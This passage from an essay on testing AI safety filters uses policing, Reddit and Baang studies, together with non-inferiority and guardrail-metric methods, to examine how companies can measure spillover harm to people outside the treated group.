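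| | Bogotá, 2016 | Medellín, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Streets in the experiment | 1,919 | 967 |
| Streets with extra patrols | 756 | 384 |
| Daily patrol time | 92 minutes, raised to 169 | About 60 minutes, raised to at least 105 |
| Length of the extra patrols | 8 months | 6 months |
| Distance bands for spillovers | 0–250 m, 250–500 m, over 500 m | 0–125 m, 125–250 m |
| Effect on nearby streets | Property crime appeared to rise; violent crime did not | Car thefts fell in nearby hot spots |
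| Estimated citywide effect | 2.6% more reported crime | About 11% fewer car thefts |

In Bogotá, the city also improved lighting and cleaned up trash on 201 streets, and the citywide estimate covers both this work and the extra policing. The estimate is about 1,000 additional crimes, but the 90% interval includes zero. In Blattman and colleagues' main estimate, the program prevented no crimes on the treated streets as a whole, although reported crime fell by 57% on the streets that received both measures.

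The effect on each nearby street was tiny. There were 77,848 streets within 250 meters of the experimental streets, so 1,000 crimes would be about one for every 78 streets over eight months. Blattman and colleagues note that the typical earlier study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group and could not have detected even moderately large spillovers. An AI company could also miss spillovers if it looked for a large change in each unfiltered account rather than a small change across millions of them.

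The distance bands are exposure mappings, with streets far from any extra patrols as the baseline. Neighboring streets usually fall into the same band because they are near the same experimental streets. Aronow and Samii's variance estimator accounts for this dependence through joint exposure probabilities. Blattman and colleagues call the dependence "fuzzy clustering" and show in simulations that it biases the estimated effects and makes ordinary standard errors too small. Both Colombian teams tested their results by redrawing the random assignment.

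Such tests are difficult to apply to displacement. Fisher's method requires a hypothesis that determines every street's crime count under every assignment. The hypothesis that patrols have no effect on crime on any street meets this requirement, but the hypothesis that they do not displace crime fails it because it leaves open what they do to the treated streets. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) raises this objection to the Bogotá analysis. The later version of that analysis had found marginally significant displacement of property crime and no significant displacement of violent crime.

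Several papers have reanalyzed the Medellín experiment with tests designed for this problem. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Randomization Tests of Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2019) restricts the test to streets and assignments for which the hypothesis determines the outcomes. It counts untreated streets within 125 meters of a treated hot spot as exposed. *Finite-Sample Valid Randomization Tests for Monotone Spillover Effects* (2025) uses several levels of exposure and tests whether crime on untreated streets moves in one direction as exposure increases. It merges levels three and above, then checks the result with a finer mapping that merges only levels five and above.

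Sadeghpour and Hartman (2026), in *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings*, estimated the effect at each distance from a hot spot. Nobody records crime at exactly 100 meters from every hot spot, so the analyst must estimate it from the closest available records. In their simulations, the resulting bias shrinks as the records become denser, but not as the number of hot spots grows. Similarly, an AI company with few records of harm to non-users could not make up for the shortage by filtering more accounts.

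Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a lasting motive, such as theft, move more easily than crimes of passion. This would explain the difference between property and violent crime in Bogotá but fits less well with Medellín, where car thefts fell in nearby hot spots too. The same distinction might apply to AI misuse. A person determined to make an abusive image of someone has more reason to try another account than a person who asks on impulse.

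But distance does not limit AI misuse in the same way, so displacement may reach every group, however distant. The police also recorded crime on every street in Bogotá, including those outside the experiment, whereas an AI company sees what happens on its own service and little of what happens on others.

### Reddit's forum bans

On June 29, 2020, the discussion site Reddit banned about 2,000 forums for hateful content but let their users stay. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, followed these users to see whether they then posted hateful content elsewhere on the site. They identified 112 of the larger banned forums and about 189,000 people who had commented in them between January and March 2020.

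They compared changes in these users' comments with changes among other Reddit users, leaving out comments in the banned forums themselves. Had those comments been included, the closures would have reduced recorded hate even if nobody had changed their behavior. The most active users of the banned forums made about 10% more comments on the rest of the site, but affected users' comments there contained about 20% fewer slurs. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no significant spillover to other users and no sign that people had recreated the forums elsewhere on Reddit.

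Activity therefore moved, but the hate largely did not. However, users of left-wing forums drove the rise in comments, while users of right-wing forums drove the fall in slurs.

The study is observational because Reddit did not choose the forums at random. Its conclusions require that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the bans, which is a strong assumption during the George Floyd protests. Aronow and Samii's standard error also does not apply, because it requires random assignment.

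Closing a forum is similar to removing one feature or model from an AI service while leaving the users' accounts open. The Reddit results suggest that some people will then use the rest of the service without continuing the abuse. But someone who wants an abusive image needs a system that will make it, so they have a stronger reason to switch services than a Reddit user, who can write a slur in any forum. A study of Reddit comments would not detect people who moved to another service. Di Lizia and Shevchenko cite work by Rizzi, who found that a stricter Twitter policy in 2020 reduced racist hate speech there but may have increased it on other platforms.

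### When a filter makes people leave

A safety measure can also affect others by changing how much its users participate. Rezaee, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Spread of (Mis)information* on Baang, a voice-based social network in Pakistan, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. For control users, moderators dealt with misinformation after it appeared. For treated users, they checked every post first and either withheld misinformation about the pandemic or added a rebuttal.

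Treated users spent 41% fewer minutes a day on the platform and listened to 25% fewer minutes of Baang's official information about the pandemic. Even when the moderators withheld all misinformation, users lost more exposure to accurate information than to false information. The delay before posts appeared may have contributed to these declines, because among people who posted, the effects appeared mostly after their first post.

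The researchers compared users according to the treatment each received. They designed the experiment so that a user's treatment did not affect how Baang distributed that user's posts. But the treatment did affect how much people used the platform, and those who used it less may also have posted and commented less. Control users would then have had less to hear, and the comparison would not show that loss.

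AI companies could see a similar response if a safety check makes their service slower or more restrictive. Some users may stop asking for harmful content, while others may take their requests to another company. The effect on other customers would differ, because Baang's users all listened to one another's posts, whereas a chatbot answers each person separately.

### The missing test of an AI safety measure

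None of these studies tested a refusal policy, a content filter or an account limit in an AI system. Only the school experiment used Aronow and Samii's estimator and conservative standard error for a spillover. The Nigerian trial used that standard error only for the video's direct effect.

AI companies may well have run more relevant tests. Rezaee and colleagues note that social media companies experiment widely but do not always share the results. Until an AI company publishes a test that measures people outside the treated group, the evidence for AI services comes from analogous settings, where results conflict on whether harm spreads, moves or falls for everyone.

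Outside researchers could adapt Jiménez-Durán's design without a company's cooperation. They could find public AI images that break a service's rules, report a random half immediately and count how many new images of the same people appear. Because the outcome would be measured for each person depicted, they would have to report all the images of one person together. They would also knowingly leave half of the abusive images unreported during the study, an ethical problem that a test of a new filter does not raise in the same form.

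## Why a conservative standard error can hide harm to others

A company that estimated the spillovers from a safety measure would still have to decide whether to launch it. A standard error that is too large can push that decision either way, depending on what the company has to prove.

A conservative variance can conflict with a cautious safety decision, even though the two words mean almost the same thing in everyday speech. The variance guards against claiming an effect that does not exist. As Harshaw and colleagues put it, the resulting intervals "support firm conclusions only under disproportionately strong evidence." If the company will hold back a launch only after a firm conclusion that the measure is harmful, it may launch despite a real harm, which is the error a cautious decision guards against.

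### One estimate, two standard errors

Suppose a company plans to launch a filter that will not run on old versions of its app, so some accounts will stay unfiltered. In the test, unfiltered accounts with a filtered contact make an average of 0.020 more abusive images a week than baseline accounts, or 12 per 100 accounts instead of 10.

The true standard error is 0.008. An interval of two standard errors on either side runs from 0.004 to 0.036, so the company detects the harm.

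If the variance estimate is 3.78 times too large, as it was on average in one of Harshaw and colleagues' school simulations, the standard error becomes 0.0156 and the interval runs from −0.011 to 0.051. A team that checks only for statistical significance will report no evidence of harm. But the best estimate is still 0.020, and the interval includes a rise of about half.

If the true harm is 0.020 and the estimates follow a bell curve, the company will detect the harm in about 69% of tests with the correct standard error, but in only 8% with the larger, conservative one.

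### Reversing the burden of proof

In a non-inferiority test, the company must show that any harm is smaller than a margin it set in advance. Drug companies use these tests to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the new drug passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its disadvantage is below the margin.

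For the filter, suppose the margin is 0.040 images per account.

| Launch rule | Correct standard error (0.004 to 0.036) | Standard error too large (−0.011 to 0.051) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch unless harm is significant | Hold back | Launch |
| Launch only if the upper limit is below 0.040 | Launch | Hold back |
| Require both | Hold back | Hold back |

Under the second rule, a wider interval makes approval harder, so a conservative standard error is also the cautious choice. However, with the correct standard error, the filter passes even though the whole interval lies above zero. The FDA guidance describes a similar case, in which a drug meets the standard despite being measurably worse than its competitor. A large margin makes this more likely, which is a reason to require both tests.

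### Guardrail metrics

Technology companies use guardrail metrics to monitor outcomes that a change is not meant to improve but must not damage. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule at the music service Spotify. If a change is meant to increase music listening, for example, podcast listening might be a guardrail. The rule recommends a launch only if:

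- at least one success metric improves significantly;
- every guardrail passes a non-inferiority test;
- no metric gets significantly worse;
- checks on the experiment itself, such as whether the groups have the expected sizes, find no problem.

For a filter, the success metric could be abusive images from filtered accounts. The guardrail metrics could be abusive images from unfiltered accounts and abusive images of people who have no account.

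Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* also lets teams choose a weaker guardrail, which counts against a launch only if the metric gets significantly worse. This version needs no margin and no extra participants, and Spotify recommends it to teams that are new to guardrails. But the harmful filter launched under this rule. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant result in such a test is not evidence that the metric is unharmed. They keep these tests mainly because choosing margins would burden non-technical staff.

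Adding more tests for significant harm can make each one less likely to detect it. In Schultzberg and colleagues' simulation, 14 tests for deterioration and quality share a 5% false alarm rate, which leaves about 0.36% for each. The filter's estimated harm is 2.5 true standard errors above zero, and a harmless filter would produce an estimate at least that large about 0.62% of the time. Because 0.62% is above the 0.36% threshold, the company would miss the harm even with the correct standard error.

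Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. Because a change must pass all of them, adding guardrails makes a harmless change less likely to pass, though it does not make a false approval more likely. With ten independent guardrails, each with an 80% chance of passing, the chance of passing all ten is 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the acceptable risk of rejecting a good change among the guardrails and the success criterion. If that risk is 20%, each of the 11 parts gets about 1.8%, so the company must plan for about 98% power on each. In their simulation with five independent success metrics and five independent guardrails, this kind of correction raised the share of good changes that passed from 26% to 86%.

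Airbnb also checks whether a test is precise enough. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes three guardrails. A team must refer a change for review if the estimated damage exceeds a threshold, if the standard error exceeds a set fraction of that threshold (such as 0.8), or, for especially sensitive metrics, if any damage is significant.

With a threshold of 0.015, the filter's estimated harm of 0.020 would trigger a review regardless of the standard error. The precision check would require a standard error below 0.012, so the inflated standard error of 0.0156 would be a reason to run the test longer. Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and reviewers eventually stopped about five of them. *AgentX* (2026) describes a similar system for recommendation algorithms, with an automatic block for severe deterioration and human review for moderate warning signs.

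### Setting the margin and sample size

The European Medicines Agency advises drug companies to set the margin in the trial protocol and justify it on clinical and statistical grounds, but says no single rule covers every clinical situation. Under the FDA's guidance, the margin can be no larger than the established drug's whole benefit, and is usually smaller. A company testing a filter has no comparable reference point for harm to outsiders. It has to decide how much extra harm would be acceptable to people who may get nothing in return.

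Margins from other fields can be badly misleading. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), a paper on an AI detector, compares its own margin with the 8 percentage points allowed in a trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia. In the filter example, a margin of eight extra abusive images per 100 accounts would allow the baseline to nearly double.

A more defensible margin might be 0.010, or one extra image per 100 accounts. The company can then calculate how large a test it needs for a harmless filter to have an 80% chance of passing. The margin has to be at least

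2 × (reported standard error) + 0.84 × (true standard error)

The first term is the distance from the estimate to the upper limit. The second allows for chance, because 80% of estimates fall below a point 0.84 standard errors above the true effect. If standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of accounts, the company needs about 5 times as many accounts as in the original test, or about 14 times as many if the variance estimate stays 3.78 times too large. A tighter variance bound would therefore let a harmless filter pass with fewer accounts and the same margin.

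A team may be tempted to drop a guardrail that requires such a large test. Schultzberg and colleagues have seen experimenters hesitate to include metrics for this reason. They warn that if decision makers still consider those metrics informally, leaving them out only makes the risks harder to control.

The company also has to choose the estimator in advance. *When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that an ordinary A/B test can be better for launch decisions than a method that removes the bias from interference. In the paper's model, customers book from a limited stock of listings. If a change moves the chance of booking in the same direction however many listings are left, the ordinary test keeps its intended false alarm rate. It also detects real effects more often than the unbiased method in realistic settings, because the unbiased estimates vary so much.

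This does not justify using an ordinary test to check a filter against a margin. Johari and colleagues say removing the bias is essential when the size of the effect matters, as it does here. The ordinary test can also fail badly if a change raises bookings in some conditions and lowers them in others. A filter that reduces abuse in some situations and displaces it in others could cause a similar problem.

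### A guardrail for people affected indirectly

*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) combines a reversed burden of proof with an exposure mapping. In its simulation, a ride-hailing company pays drivers to work in certain zones of New York City, which can draw drivers away from neighboring zones. The guardrail protects the 46 zones, out of 232, with the longest waits. The data on demand and waiting times are real, but the effects of the payments are simulated.

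The company has to choose among several possible sets of zones. For most of them, the experiment never produced some of the exposures the plan would create, so the method also uses results from similar exposures, which may introduce bias. For each plan, Kim and colleagues calculate the worst plausible effect on the protected zones, allowing for chance and this bias. The company then chooses the plan with the largest estimated gain among those that pass, or changes nothing.

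The table gives results for six months of data in the scenario where only the protected zones lose trips to their neighbors.

| | Using the estimate alone | Kim and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen plans that broke the guardrail | 16% | 0.06% |
| Tests that ended with no change | 2% | 26% |
| Average gain in trips per half hour | 307 | 176 |

The cautious rule almost eliminated harmful choices but gave up 43% of the gain, though some of the gain made without the rule came from plans that broke the guardrail. The rule gave up less when there was more data. The company made no change in 76% of tests with one month of data, but in only 4% with two years.

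Reversing the burden of proof does not protect outsiders if the exposure mapping misses a spillover that biases the estimate or makes its variance estimate too small. When Kim and colleagues added spillovers between distant zones connected by trips but left them out of the mapping, more than half of the chosen plans broke the guardrail. With the right mapping, the margin of error was typically about 18 times the permitted loss, and 98% of tests ended with no change.

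### The cost of each default

The FDA placed a similar burden of proof on diabetes drugs in 2008, after a 2007 analysis suggested that the widely used drug Avandia might increase the risk of heart attacks. As *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus* explains, a company had to compare rates of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death between patients taking the new drug and a control group. To win approval, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company also had to run a safety trial after approval. *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* notes that underpowered studies could prevent approval, so a lack of evidence counted against the drug.

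*FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* (Mezher, 2020) reports that by March 2020, none of the many trials prompted by the rule had found an increased risk. That month, the FDA withdrew the rule and proposed a broader approach to safety testing. Yet in 2018, an FDA panel had voted to continue the trials in an improved form. Several had found unexpected benefits, including one drug's positive effect on the kidneys, according to the *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit*. Doctors also learned from the trials how to use the drugs better.

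Delay does more direct harm when the product is a safety measure. Suppose a filter prevents 6 abusive images a week per 100 accounts, and a service with a million accounts has turned it on for half of them. Each extra week of testing then allows about 30,000 images that a full launch would have prevented. Delaying a policy that stops a chatbot from encouraging suicide could lead to deaths.

The argument for waiting is that the people harmed may have had no say. An experiment might send abusers to another tool to make images of a woman who has no account. She cannot opt out by leaving the service, as a user could, and a large average benefit does not compensate her.

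A company could reduce both problems by following the FDA's two-step approach. It could require a fairly wide margin before a limited launch and a narrower one before a full launch, while keeping a random group unfiltered for comparison. It could also watch for sudden damage. Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues describe a system that provides near real-time results for the first 24 hours of an experiment in *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*.

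This works best for harms that appear quickly and that the company can undo. Switching off a filter does not retrieve an image that has already spread. If a measure could plausibly cause irreversible harm to outsiders, the company should have to meet the narrower margin before even a limited launch.

### Harms too rare for a bell curve

Suppose a severe incident, such as a credible threat to someone's life, normally occurs once per million account-weeks, and a filter doubles that rate among unfiltered accounts with a filtered contact. Even if incidents are independent, the company would need about 70 of them across two equally large groups to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Collecting that many would take about 47 million account-weeks.

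With only a few incidents, the usual interval can be wrong in either direction. If the exposed group has five incidents and an equally large baseline group has none, the interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 9.5, which excludes zero. But if each incident were equally likely to occur in either group, all five would fall in the same group 6.25% of the time, so the result is not significant at the 5% level.

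If neither group has an incident, the estimated harm, its standard error and the upper limit are all zero, so the filter passes a non-inferiority test with any margin. Reversing the burden of proof gives no protection here unless the company also changes how it calculates the limit.

A better limit comes from the probability of seeing no incidents. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent account-weeks is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit on the rate. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the company would need about 3 million account-weeks without an incident, and more if many accounts depended on the same supplier.

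The company can also study groups in which incidents are more common. The 2008 diabetes rule recommended including patients at higher risk of cardiovascular disease so that trials would have enough events for what an FDA discussion document calls "a meaningful estimate of risk". An AI company could study people whom abusers have already targeted, although the results might not apply to everyone else. It could also count a more common warning sign, such as threatening messages, but only if the filter is likely to affect the messages and the severe incidents in the same way. Staff should investigate each severe incident as it happens, because dozens more could occur before the difference is statistically significant.

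### Choosing the variance bound after seeing the results

A team that chooses its variance bound after seeing the results can often get the decision it wants. In the filter example, a team that wanted to launch could use the larger standard error if the rule was "launch unless harm is significant", and the smaller one if the rule required an upper limit below 0.040. Both standard errors could come from valid methods.

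Picking the smallest estimate also loses the statistical guarantee. If two independent methods are each equally likely to give 0.5 or 1.5 times the true variance, each is right on average, but the smaller of the two estimates averages only 0.75 times the true variance. Harshaw and colleagues warn of a less obvious way to make a bound anti-conservative, which is to use outcomes from the test to build the prediction that guides an optimized bound, although this may work in large samples under suitable conditions.

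The company should therefore record its choice of bound, the margin, the sample size and the rule for an inconclusive result before the test. It should also decide in advance how to handle rare harms, because a team that has seen zero incidents has little reason to ask for a stricter limit.
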